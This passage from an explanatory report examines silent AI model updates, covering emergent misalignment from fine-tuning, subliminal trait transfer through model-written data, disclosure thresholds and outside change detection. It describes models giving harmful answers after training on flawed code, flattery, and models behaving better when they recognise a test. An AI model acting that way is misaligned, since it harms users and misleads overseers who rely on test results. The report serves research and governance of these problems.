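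These incidents are anecdotes, and each company investigated itself. Researchers have also produced similar surprises deliberately, under controlled conditions.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the training data contained only code, yet the model began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as telling users to electrocute themselves. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The best-known rate of harmful answers, 20%, comes from eight questions that Betley's team picked because the results were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

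Those two figures come from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, a large replication by Schreiber and Goldstein (2026). They fine-tuned two versions of each model, one on insecure code and one on secure code, and compared how the versions completed 240 unfinished sentences. For a sentence that began with someone betraying the speaker's trust, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered "end the friendship" after training on secure code, and described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

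GPT-4o again became misaligned, with the largest effect, 23.1 percentage points, on a test of deception. The 12 open models were much less consistent. Only two became significantly misaligned in both training runs, and three others did so in only one. The two runs differed only in the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. The same change could therefore give a developer something important to disclose after one run but not after another.

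Schreiber and Goldstein conclude, reassuringly, that training could often be stopped before the model became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure coding skill after 8 of 40 training steps, with no significant wider effect, and its alignment then fell sharply. But developers would have to test the model's behaviour during training to know when to stop. Stopping early also worked less well for models trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, and none could learn even 90% of the task first.

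Domingues and colleagues kept the training recipe constant and varied the model. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. For each kind, they expressed the change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

Δ = (r_new − r_old) / (1 − r_old),

where r is the rate of bad answers. A rise from 10% to 55% gives 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the results ran from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Controls trained on the same prompts with good answers barely moved.

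Some of that gap may have other causes. Ministral also lost general ability, which can look like misalignment, and the training method left much of Qwen's unusual architecture untouched. The other six models still ranged from 0.079 to 0.306. Model size doesn't reliably predict susceptibility either. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, a trend driven mainly by models with over 200 billion parameters (individual weights). Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship, but their largest model had 70 billion.

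*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tested answers that people had written to chemistry questions online, which a serious developer might more plausibly use to train a chatbot than insecure code or reckless medical advice. The most downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but even the most upvoted caused some.

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins is a milder example from a commercial product. OpenAI applied the reward that caused it only when training the "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins, or roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Yet as the habit grew during Nerdy training, it grew by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt, and OpenAI concluded that it had spread beyond that personality.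 Users who hadn't chosen the Nerdy personality would have had little reason to think a notice about its new reward concerned them. This hardly matters with goblins, but a tendency to flatter could spread in the same way.

### Traits hidden in the data

Developers often train models on text written by other models. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that this can pass on traits that no reader could detect in the text, an effect they named subliminal learning.

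Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed the same basic design. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded outputs that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining examples. When they asked the student about its favourite animal, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% in the strongest standard setting.

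Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights, and vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt. The student that chose wolves in 50.4% of answers did so in only 12.9% when they removed the system prompt used in training.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Telling the teacher to love cats shifts its internal activity in a particular direction. The shift slightly alters which numbers it produces, and a student trained to imitate those numbers acquires much the same shift, along with the love of cats. Traits that lack an effective direction of this kind don't transfer. In one model, these included a love of raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs.

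More recent work suggests that the effect is less limited than Nief and colleagues thought. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced it while training all the weights of a small model, and found faint traces of it between different models. Among students that outscored every control, the median gain was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 when they had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that training on numbers also shifted how students represented images, and that the shift grew from 0.81% after 10,000 sequences to 5.44% after 100,000.

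In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested preferences that are closer to values than a fondness for wolves is. They trained teacher models on survey answers that favoured one social group over another, such as Democrats over Republicans. Student models then picked up the teachers' leanings from task data that contained no explicit opinion questions.

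It is unclear how often this happens in commercial training. But a developer could truthfully describe such data as "arithmetic exercises" and still leave out the important part, which is the model that wrote them. A useful log would also name that model.

### Large changes with small effects

Input-based triggers can also raise false alarms. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked models' stances on topics such as immigration throughout training. Ordinary fine-tuning set these stances quickly. In one case, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of the training.

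The models then went through preference optimization, a training stage that uses pairs of better and worse answers. Bhatia and colleagues tried three methods on three topics, and in eight of the nine combinations no stance moved by more than 0.2. They call the changes minimal. A shift of 0.2 seems too large for that description, but many shifts were much smaller. They say the stances changed little because the better and worse answers in the standard dataset expressed nearly the same values. When they built pairs whose values differed clearly, the same kind of training did change the models' stances.

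Even a detailed description of the training data might not be enough to tell how retraining changed a model. Liu and colleagues further trained models that already leaned towards one party on a balanced mixture of opinions. Ordinary fine-tuning brought the models close to neutral, but direct preference optimization on the same mixture left them about as partisan as before. In both cases, a developer could announce that it had retrained its model on politically balanced data.

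Training compute is an even worse guide. The edits to Grok's prompt used none, and fine-tuning can use very little. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each would therefore take 6 × 70 billion × 3 million, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁸, operations. That is roughly an eight-millionth of the 10²⁵ at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Yet fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%, according to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026).

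Compute thresholds can reasonably be defended as a way to track capability, though a model can start flattering people without becoming more capable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that improvements made after the main training run are unlikely to let a model overtake several generations of larger ones. The link between compute and capability is disputed, and *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing thresholds ignore the computing power a model uses while answering.

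A more promising predictor is how far the new version's answers have moved from the old version's. In the experiments in *RL's Razor* (2025), this distance, measured on the task a model was learning, reliably predicted how much of its other abilities the model lost, whatever the training method. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52. A developer can measure the distance only by running both versions, so it describes behaviour rather than inputs.

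### What input-based triggers are good for

Abraham and Bucknall propose "component triggers", which would require a developer to log any change to certain parts of a deployed system within a fixed period. They would use these alongside triggers based on behaviour. The incidents with GPT-4o, Claude Code and Grok suggest what such a log could have contained on the day of each change.

| Change | What the log could have shown | What it would have missed |
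|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | A new reward signal based on users' ratings | The flattery |
| Claude Code bug, March 2026 | Old reasoning cleared once after an idle hour | The clearing at every turn |
| Claude Code word limits, April 2026 | The exact wording of the new instruction | The loss of quality |
| Grok prompt, May 2025 | The edit, but only if the log recorded the live prompt automatically | Nothing important, since the edit itself called for the political response |
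| Grok code update, July 2025 | The old instructions, if the log recorded everything the model received | How Grok would apply them on X |

People could rarely have foreseen the effect from the log. The log would still have had advantages over a test of behaviour. A developer normally knows before release which component it is about to change, so it doesn't have to predict anything or wait for complaints. The developer also can't avoid the duty by neglecting to run tests.

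An outsider with access can also check the log. An auditor can tell in minutes whether the prompt in use matches the last published one, whereas deciding whether a model has become more flattering takes a large set of prompts and some agreement about what flattery is. InfoQ describes a Reddit user who reported finding the word limits still in Claude Code's prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. An official copy of the live prompt would settle such disputes.

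A minimum size would spoil these advantages, because a rule that exempted prompt edits of fewer than 50 words would have exempted Anthropic's 22-word edit. It is better to log every change to a listed component, however small, and use evidence about behaviour to decide which entries need a warning. Most entries would interest nobody, but a programmer whose tool had started losing earlier context in early April 2026 could have searched the log and found that on 26 March Anthropic had changed how it handled old reasoning.

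## Measuring a change in behaviour and setting a numerical threshold

A developer could decide which entries in its log need a warning by running a test battery (a fixed set of prompts) on the old and new versions, measuring how much the behaviour has changed, and disclosing the change if the difference exceeds a limit. Whether this works depends largely on what the developer measures and which earlier version it uses for comparison.

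### Update opacity

People who use an AI system every day learn when to trust it. A doctor might know that a diagnostic program is unreliable for very old patients, or that most of its overnight alerts are false. An update can make this knowledge outdated without the doctor noticing. In 2025 the philosopher Joshua Hatherley described a related problem, which he called update opacity. It occurs when an expert can't work out why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input.

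In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue that users don't need the full technical cause of a change, only enough information to judge how far to rely on the new version. That information may be unrecorded, too technical to use, or in a document that nobody has time to read in an emergency. Disclosing every update would overload people, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose a rule for identifying the updates that matter.

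Before releasing a system, the provider draws up a profile, which is a list of things to measure and a method for measuring each one. The results at time t form a list of numbers, m(t) = (m₁(t), …, mₙ(t)). The provider also divides the possible results into levels, where the top level might be accuracy above 90%. If an update takes the system out of its level, the provider has to take drastic action, such as withdrawing the update or having the system reassessed.

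Most updates leave the system on the same level, and for these the provider measures the distance between the current results and the results at the original release. It discloses the update if that distance exceeds a limit:

if Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε, disclose the update,

where t₀ is the original release, tᵢ is the latest update, Δ is the distance and ε is the limit. One simple distance adds up the sizes of all the changes:

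Δ = |m₁(tᵢ) − m₁(t₀)| + … + |mₙ(tᵢ) − mₙ(t₀)|.

Ferrario and Hatherley's main example is an imaginary program for emergency stroke care. It reads brain scans and patient details, then recommends on-site treatment, transfer to a specialist centre, or monitoring. After eight months, a firmware upgrade alters the images from the hospitals' scanners, so the provider retrains the program on newer cases. Its overall performance improves slightly and it stays on the top level. But it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate stroke scores, and its recommendations in borderline cases flip more often.

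With some invented figures, the calculation might look like this:

| Measure | At release | After the update | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 92% | 1 |
| False alarms | 12% | 11% | 1 |
| Transfers recommended for over-75s with moderate scores | 30% | 38% | 8 |
| Distance | | | 10 |

If the limit is 5 points, the provider has to disclose the update. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest a banner in the program, giving the date and warning that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may have changed. Doctors could tap it for details, and auditors would get a fuller record.

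Without the third row, however, the distance would be only 2 points and the provider would not have to tell anyone. The rule protects elderly patients only if someone thought to measure their transfers beforehand. The rule also counts the two improvements like declines, although the provider can give declines more weight.

The rule would also leave a record of who knew what. In the same example, a junior doctor who hasn't heard about the update wrongly keeps an elderly patient under observation instead of sending them to the specialist centre. The provider can show that the program stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change. Under the rule, there would be either a notice that the hospital had acknowledged or a documented decision by the provider, which others could review, that the update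 was too small to disclose.

### Choosing the baseline

Ferrario and Hatherley compare each update with the original release, so small changes that add up count towards the threshold. Suppose a chatbot refuses 2% of harmless medical questions, each update adds 0.5 points, and the developer must disclose any change of more than 2 points. If the developer compared each version only with the previous one, it would measure 0.5 points every time and never have to disclose anything, even after 20 updates had raised the rate to 12%. Compared with the original, the change would reach 2.5 points at the fifth update, and the developer would have to disclose it.

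But if the developer always keeps the original baseline, every update from the sixth onward also exceeds the limit, even if it changes nothing. The developer can avoid this by making each disclosed version the new baseline. In the example, it would then disclose the fifth, tenth and fifteenth updates.

Comparing each new version only with the last disclosed one can miss a sudden change. If the refusal rate goes from 3% in the disclosed version to 4.5% and then to 1.5%, neither new version differs from the disclosed one by more than 1.5 points, but the second update cut the rate by 3 points. As with accounting errors, the developer therefore has to check both the latest change and the total change since the last disclosure, and disclose if either is too large.

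Customers may need another baseline. A company that tested the chatbot in July wants to know how today's version differs from July's, whatever the developer has disclosed since. If the developer published the results for every version, each customer could calculate the change since the version it tested.

### Detecting a change and judging its importance

A chatbot's answers vary by chance, so a small difference between two versions may not be real. The number of prompts needed to detect a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂ is approximately

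n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

for each version. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of the tests in which nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it will detect a real change of this size four times out of five. For a rise in refusals from 2% to 3%,

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.01² ≈ 3,800.

The formula applies when each version is tested on different prompts. If the developer runs the same prompts on both and the new version refuses everything the old one did plus another 1% of the prompts, about 800 prompts are enough.

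With more prompts, a developer can detect much smaller changes. Detecting a rise from 2% to 2.1% takes about 315,000 prompts per version, which is feasible for a large company. If the rise is in how often a model refuses questions about recipes, it means one extra refusal per thousand questions, and hardly anyone would want a notice about it. The statistical test would give the same result for an equal rise in how often a chatbot encourages suicidal users to harm themselves, which would matter a great deal.

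A small battery, by contrast, can easily miss a real change. With 200 prompts per version, a developer has only about a 10% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%. A finding of "no significant change" may therefore just mean that the developer tested too few prompts, and the ruling against Matrixx suggests that it would be a weak reason for ignoring credible complaints.

A disclosure rule also has to specify what happens when test results are uncertain. Suppose the limit is again 2 points, and a test with 3,800 prompts per version finds a rise from 2% to 3.6%. The best estimate is 1.6 points, but the true rise could plausibly be between 0.9 and 2.3. If the rule requires disclosure only when the test shows that the change exceeds the limit, the developer can stay silent and has a reason to keep its tests small. If the rule requires disclosure unless the test shows that the change is below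 the limit, the developer must publish a notice or test more. With ten times as many prompts and the same estimate, the range would narrow to about 1.4 to 1.8 points, and the developer would have shown that no notice was needed. The second rule seems better because it rewards careful testing.

### Three triggers and three duties

The only outcome of Ferrario and Hatherley's rule is disclosure. Abraham and Bucknall combine their component triggers with two other kinds of trigger, and each kind has its own duty. Together, the three kinds would replace vague legal phrases such as "material change".

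| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety battery, or a dangerous ability that the system lacked before | Evaluate the system again in full and possibly reconsider its classification under the EU AI Act |
| Drift | Answers to a large battery of prompts move further than a calibrated limit | Update the system's documentation |
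| Component | Any change to the system prompt, classifiers, document retrieval, routing, tools, computing allowance or tokenizer | Log the change within a fixed period |

A developer can measure drift by running the same prompts on both versions and measuring the distance between the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are closer together when the answers have similar meanings. The developer can also check whether the new version still follows instructions about format, such as returning a table with the right columns, because software that reads the answers may depend on it.

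Abraham and Bucknall describe the numerical thresholds as illustrative. The triggers refer to "a defined threshold" and "a calibrated threshold", so someone would still have to supply the figures. Abraham and Bucknall also do not try to resolve which behaviours matter, which they call a normative choice.

Applying the triggers to earlier cases shows how much depends on that choice. Anthropic's 22-word edit to the Claude Code prompt would go in the log. The new biology screen on Fable 5 would too, and it would probably also require a full re-evaluation if the safety battery included biology questions. The list of components doesn't include retraining, so the flattering GPT-4o update would have had to set off one of the other two triggers. Flattery is neither a refusal nor obviously a dangerous ability, so only the drift trigger would remain, and that only requires the developer to update the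 documentation. A developer that wanted a stronger response to flattery would have to add a test for it to the safety battery.

### Detecting changes from outside

Both proposals depend on the developer's own measurements, at least at first. Researchers have also developed ways for outsiders to detect changes to a model with only ordinary access to its API.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares answers to the same prompts from two sources, such as an API today and the same API last month, by counting the positions at which two answers contain the same token. Suppose two old answers match at 12 positions on average, two new answers also match at 12, and an old and a new answer match at 9. Ignoring some scaling, the distance between the two sources is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If nothing had changed, an old and a new answer would also match at about 12 positions, and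 the distance would be close to zero.

Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's openly released Llama models and found that 11 gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's original weights. Some services' answers differed more from the original's than a different model's would have.

The method can also use other features of the answers, such as whether they pass an automatic check, which would be useful for finding value-relevant changes. For example, a test that recorded only whether each answer was a refusal would detect changes in how often the model refuses and ignore changes in wording.

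Another method is much cheaper. Before a language model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token it might choose, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly send the letter "x", request one token in reply, and compare the average log probabilities from two periods. In their experiments, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. They checked 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and the other two said they could not share details.

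*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model when its service doesn't return log probabilities. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned them. For the rest, the researchers look for prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely output. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so an answer that used to vary becomes the same every time. They monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed that in one of these cases the company had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to an entirely different model.

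*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang et al., 2026) presents a test for detecting whether a company that resells access to other companies' models has secretly substituted a cheaper one. In the test, a model picks from a short list of numbers, letters or colours, 50 times for each of five prompts. Models pick some options more often than others, and the pattern identifies the model. The test worked on 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol.

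The table gives the figures that each method's inventors report. AUC is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Less than $1 per audit | Median power of 77.4% against changes such as lower numerical precision |
| Log-probability tracking | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | AUC of 0.915 |
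| Near-tied prompts | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | AUC of 0.9 |
| Picking from short lists | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit | More than 99.5% correct decisions for each of four models |

The accuracy figures come from different tests, so most are not directly comparable. But the log-probability study also ran model equality testing on its own set of small changes. Model equality testing scored 0.670 on that set and would have cost $146 a year.

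All these methods are better at showing that something has changed than at showing what. If a model's favourite number goes from 7 to 4, that doesn't show whether the model has started to flatter people. The cause may also be new hardware or, as Miao and colleagues found, a different configuration of the same model. Finding no difference doesn't guarantee that the model is unchanged, either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied model equality testing to resold APIs, warns that the test covers only the samples evaluated and does not certify that a seller is serving the right model. Some other tests need a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders don't have for a closed model such as Claude. *DiFR* (2025), for example, describes a test that compares each answer with about 100 from a local copy.

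These tests would still be a good check on a developer's log. If an outsider detects a lasting change on 12 May and the log has no entry for that week, someone should ask the developer why. The outsider could then run a larger and more expensive battery of tests to find out whether the model's refusals or flattery have changed.

### How EU bank rules combine numbers and lists

EU bank regulators have set numerical thresholds for model changes for more than ten years. Banks must hold capital to absorb losses, and riskier loans require more of it. Some banks have permission to estimate this risk with their own models. They use the estimates to calculate their risk-weighted exposure, roughly the size of their loans adjusted for risk. A bank can therefore reduce the capital it must hold by changing a model so that its loans look safer.

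Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014), a bank needs permission for any model change that cuts the whole group's risk-weighted credit exposure by at least 1.5%, or the exposure covered by that model by at least 15%. Smaller changes need two months' notice if they cut the model's exposure by at least 5%. The regulation also lists types of change that need permission or notice whatever their effect on exposure. Banks can report all other changes after making them, at least once a year.

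For example, take a group with €200 billion of risk-weighted credit exposure, of which its mortgage model covers €30 billion and its boat-loan model covers €1 billion. Leaving aside the lists, the limits would work like this:

| Change | Share of the model's exposure | Share of the group's exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage model, cut of €2.4 billion | 8% | 1.2% | Two months' notice |
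| Mortgage model, cut of €3.3 billion | 11% | 1.65% | Permission |
| Boat-loan model, cut of €160 million | 16% | 0.08% | Permission |

Measuring the same change against two totals keeps changes to a small model from being overlooked just because the bank is large. A similar pair of limits would have helped with Fable 5's hidden restriction, which was rare overall but perhaps common for some customers.

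The numerical limits count only reductions in exposure, because supervisors worry mainly about banks holding too little capital. The regulation also forbids banks from splitting one material change into several smaller ones, and requires them to choose the strictest category when they are unsure which applies. AI rules could copy both provisions almost word for word.

However, the European Banking Authority, which drafts these standards, reported in its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) that the lists classed so many changes as material that they strained supervisors' resources. Supervisors had less time to investigate problems they had found themselves, and banks had to wait to put improvements into use.

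The draft would therefore shorten the list of changes that always need permission. Replacing a simple linear model with a neural network would stay on the list. Adding a new risk factor to a model would usually need only advance notice, unless the effect exceeded the numerical limits. Banks would also have to add up the effects of similar modifications to the same rating system before comparing them with the limits. However, a bank that phased in a change over more than a year, under a plan it had notified to the supervisor, could compare each part with the limits separately.

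Under the draft, a bank must notify the supervisor before it drops a test of its own models without replacing it, or lowers a pass mark. If it makes the checks stricter, it can report the change afterwards. A similar rule for AI could set a lower disclosure threshold for loosened safeguards, which users are less likely to notice than tightened ones.

The draft was not yet law in June 2026, when the EBA listed it as "Not yet applicable", and the 2014 regulation was still in force in July.

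Bank supervisors can set a threshold more easily than anyone doing so for chatbots, because they can express very different changes in a common unit, euros of risk-weighted exposure, and they know which direction of change to worry about. Even so, they have never relied on numbers alone. The draft keeps a list of changes so fundamental that they count as material whatever their measured effect. An AI rule would need a longer list, since its measurements would miss more. The list might include a new policy on suicidal users, a change of position on a political dispute, or opening the system to children.

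### Objections to numerical limits

An average can hide a large change for a small group. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's users write in Spanish, and an update raises refusals from 2% to 12% for them while cutting refusals from 2% to 1.5% for everyone else. The overall rate is then 0.05 × 12% + 0.95 × 1.5%, or about 2%, almost the same as before the update. An average would also hide a large change for the elderly stroke patients.

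The developer can set a limit for each group, but more tests produce more false alarms. With 40 groups and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, it should expect two false alarms even if nothing has changed. A stricter standard for each group can bring the overall risk of a false alarm back to about 5%, but detecting a rise from 2% to 3% would then take about 8,100 prompts per group instead of 3,800. Under the stricter standard, detecting a rise from 2% to 12% would take only about 200 prompts per group. A developer can therefore check many groups for large shifts, though it still has to think of which groups to check.

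Developers can also train a system to do well on a test battery they know. A new version's refusal rate might stay steady on 1,000 familiar questions while its behaviour changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the battery regularly, or letting qualified outsiders use private prompts, but they accept that this would only reduce the problem. New prompts also have no earlier results to compare with, so the developer would have to keep the earlier version running, along with its system prompt and classifiers, for testers to try the prompts on both versions.

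A company can cheat more directly by recognising test prompts and handling them differently. Miao and colleagues point out that a dishonest reseller could send likely test questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Private prompts that look like ordinary requests would make this harder.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. This can distort a comparison between two versions, especially if one recognises tests more often than the other. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 4% of real users both before and after an update, but never gives them when it recognises a test. The old version recognises 20% of the tests, so its measured rate is 0.8 × 4% = 3.2%. The new version recognises 60%, so its measured rate is 0.4 × 4% = 1.6%, half the old figure, even though the rate for real users hasn't changed.

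A developer can make tests harder for the model to recognise by rerunning real conversations, with users' permission and their personal details removed. The developer could also report how often each version's outputs mention the possibility of being tested. A sharp rise between versions would be a reason to doubt any improvement in the other results.

The most fundamental objection is that choosing and weighting the measures is a value judgement. For example, one update might raise the rate at which a chatbot refuses harmless questions by 3 points, and another might raise the rate at which it flatters users by 3 points. Suppose the developer must disclose any update whose weighted distance exceeds 2. If it gives refusals a weight of 1 and flattery a weight of 0.5, the distances are 3 and 1.5, so it discloses only the first update. If it reversed the weights, it would disclose only the second.

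Setting a separate limit for each behaviour avoids combining refusals and flattery into one score, but someone still has to choose the limits. Ferrario and Hatherley accept that no single method can determine the right measures and thresholds, and they want providers to justify their choices case by case and record the reasons. Verbal tests such as "important to a reasonable user" also involve value judgements, which are harder to see because nobody has to write down how much each behaviour counts. If the developer published those weightings, a charity that works with lonely teenagers could at least argue that flattery should count as much as refusals.

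## The costs of silent change and of disclosing too much

Developers disclose much less about their updates than any of these rules would require. In August 2026 Abraham and Bucknall published the Silent Updates Scorecard, which rates nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It also rates seven hosts, such as AWS Bedrock and Together AI, which run other companies' models.

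### How much developers disclose now

The Scorecard has 29 questions about the nine developers, including whether a customer can pin an exact version, what the changelog contains, how the company retires old models, and whether outsiders may test a model and publish the results. One person answered them all from public documents, terms of service and ordinary API responses, and recorded a dated source and quotation for each score. Where a page had changed, the rater used archived copies from up to a year earlier.

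The average developer scored 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8. Cohere and AI21 could score at most 35 because two questions about chatbots did not apply to them. If each company's score is divided by its own maximum, the average is 45.0% and Cohere narrowly beats OpenAI.

The answers to single questions are more informative than the totals.

| What the company does publicly | Companies out of nine |
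|---|---|
| Keeps a changelog or release notes | 8 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Describes changes in the behaviour of existing models | 3 or 4 |
| Flags changes relevant to safety in its changelog | 2 |
| Offers a changelog that software can read | 2 |
| Lets an outsider match a served model to its safety evaluation | 0 |

The third row is uncertain because Abraham and Bucknall write that the count is four but give it as three in the score beside the text, and none of their tables breaks the count down by company. Either way, most of the nine companies announce new models and prices but not changes in how an existing model behaves.

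OpenAI's GPT-5 shows why the last row is zero. Its forty-page safety document reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but API developers get dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the document doesn't say which of these produced the results. Anthropic comes closest to an exception, because it ran its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released snapshot. But some of the figures for dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Customers also have to trust Anthropic that the model answering today is the one it tested.

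Six of the seven hosts scored three out of four. That 75% isn't comparable with the developers' 44.4%, because the hosts faced only four extra questions.

Relying on one rater is a weakness. The other author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so we don't know how often two raters would agree. A two-point difference in scoring would be enough to put Google level with Anthropic. The zero is more reliable, because the rater looked for counterexamples before accepting any question on which all nine companies failed. A low score shows that outsiders can't see much, but not that a company changes its models often or has anything to hide.

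Outsiders could fill some of the gaps by testing the models themselves, but six of the nine developers have terms of service that may forbid it. Only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking outright. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI forbid using their services to develop competing products, and a company could plausibly stretch that language to cover comparing models. Counting all six as restrictive is therefore a cautious reading of the contracts, but the risk is enough to deter a university's lawyers. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and press reports cited by Abraham and Bucknall mentioned benchmarking among the concerns.

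One proposal is a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, a tester might have to publish its methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the developer within a fixed period. The notification rule needs care, because a developer that heard about a test in advance could prepare for it. The ban on commercial purposes would exclude a company that sells a medical product built on the model, even though that company probably has the best reason to test it.

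### What silence costs

The most obvious harm of silent change is that people rely on a system that no longer exists. DeepSeek documented ten releases under the name deepseek-chat, about two months apart. A company that tested the model twice a year, and assumed between tests that the same name meant the same model, would have been relying on outdated results most of the time. It could have found the releases in DeepSeek's records, but only if it knew to look.

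Safety evaluations go out of date in the same way, and sometimes they never applied to the product being used. Microsoft's Azure puts a content filter on OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not, so a test of refusals on one is weak evidence about the other. None of the seven developers with a consumer chatbot discloses which dated snapshot runs it. A regulator who sees a chatbot give a dangerous answer therefore can't tell whether hospital software built on a model with the same name would give it too.

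When a company changes a model silently, users also lose the chance to object. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company temporarily brought GPT-4o back for paying users, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). They could organise because they knew which model had gone and when. People who only sense that a chatbot has become colder have no specific change to object to. But protest doesn't prove that a change was wrong. One researcher quoted in the same paper warned that a model tuned for emotional warmth can lead its users to resist its retirement, which would make their attachment itself a safety concern.

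This attachment can make changes painful. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues compared Reddit posts, 54,861 in all, from the 30 days before and the 30 days after each of two updates. In the first, in February 2023, the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. The second was the arrival of GPT-5 in ChatGPT. The team classified each post as positive, neutral or negative, identified its main emotion, and looked for expressions of loss and references to mental health.

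The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forum. Among posts that expressed a loss of attachment, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". These mentions are not diagnoses. People who post on Reddit are probably more enthusiastic than most users, and an update that upsets people may also change who posts.

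*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* reports that the rise in negative posts after the Replika update lasted for close to a month. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a related survey in which Replika users expected to be about as disappointed by the loss of their companion as by the loss of a favourite app, brand or car, but to mourn it more. Only a beloved pet ranked higher. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss* (2026), a review of 14 studies by Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, found that updates, new filters and shutdowns were associated with distress, depressive symptoms and grief, but could not show that the changes caused them.

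Most of the harm in these cases came from the change itself, not from silence about it. The negative share rose by 13 points after the GPT-5 change, which is a large rise given that OpenAI had advertised the model in advance. The share rose by 25 points for Replika, but the difference doesn't show that announcements prevent distress. Replika sells intimacy and ChatGPT mostly doesn't, which could explain the whole difference.

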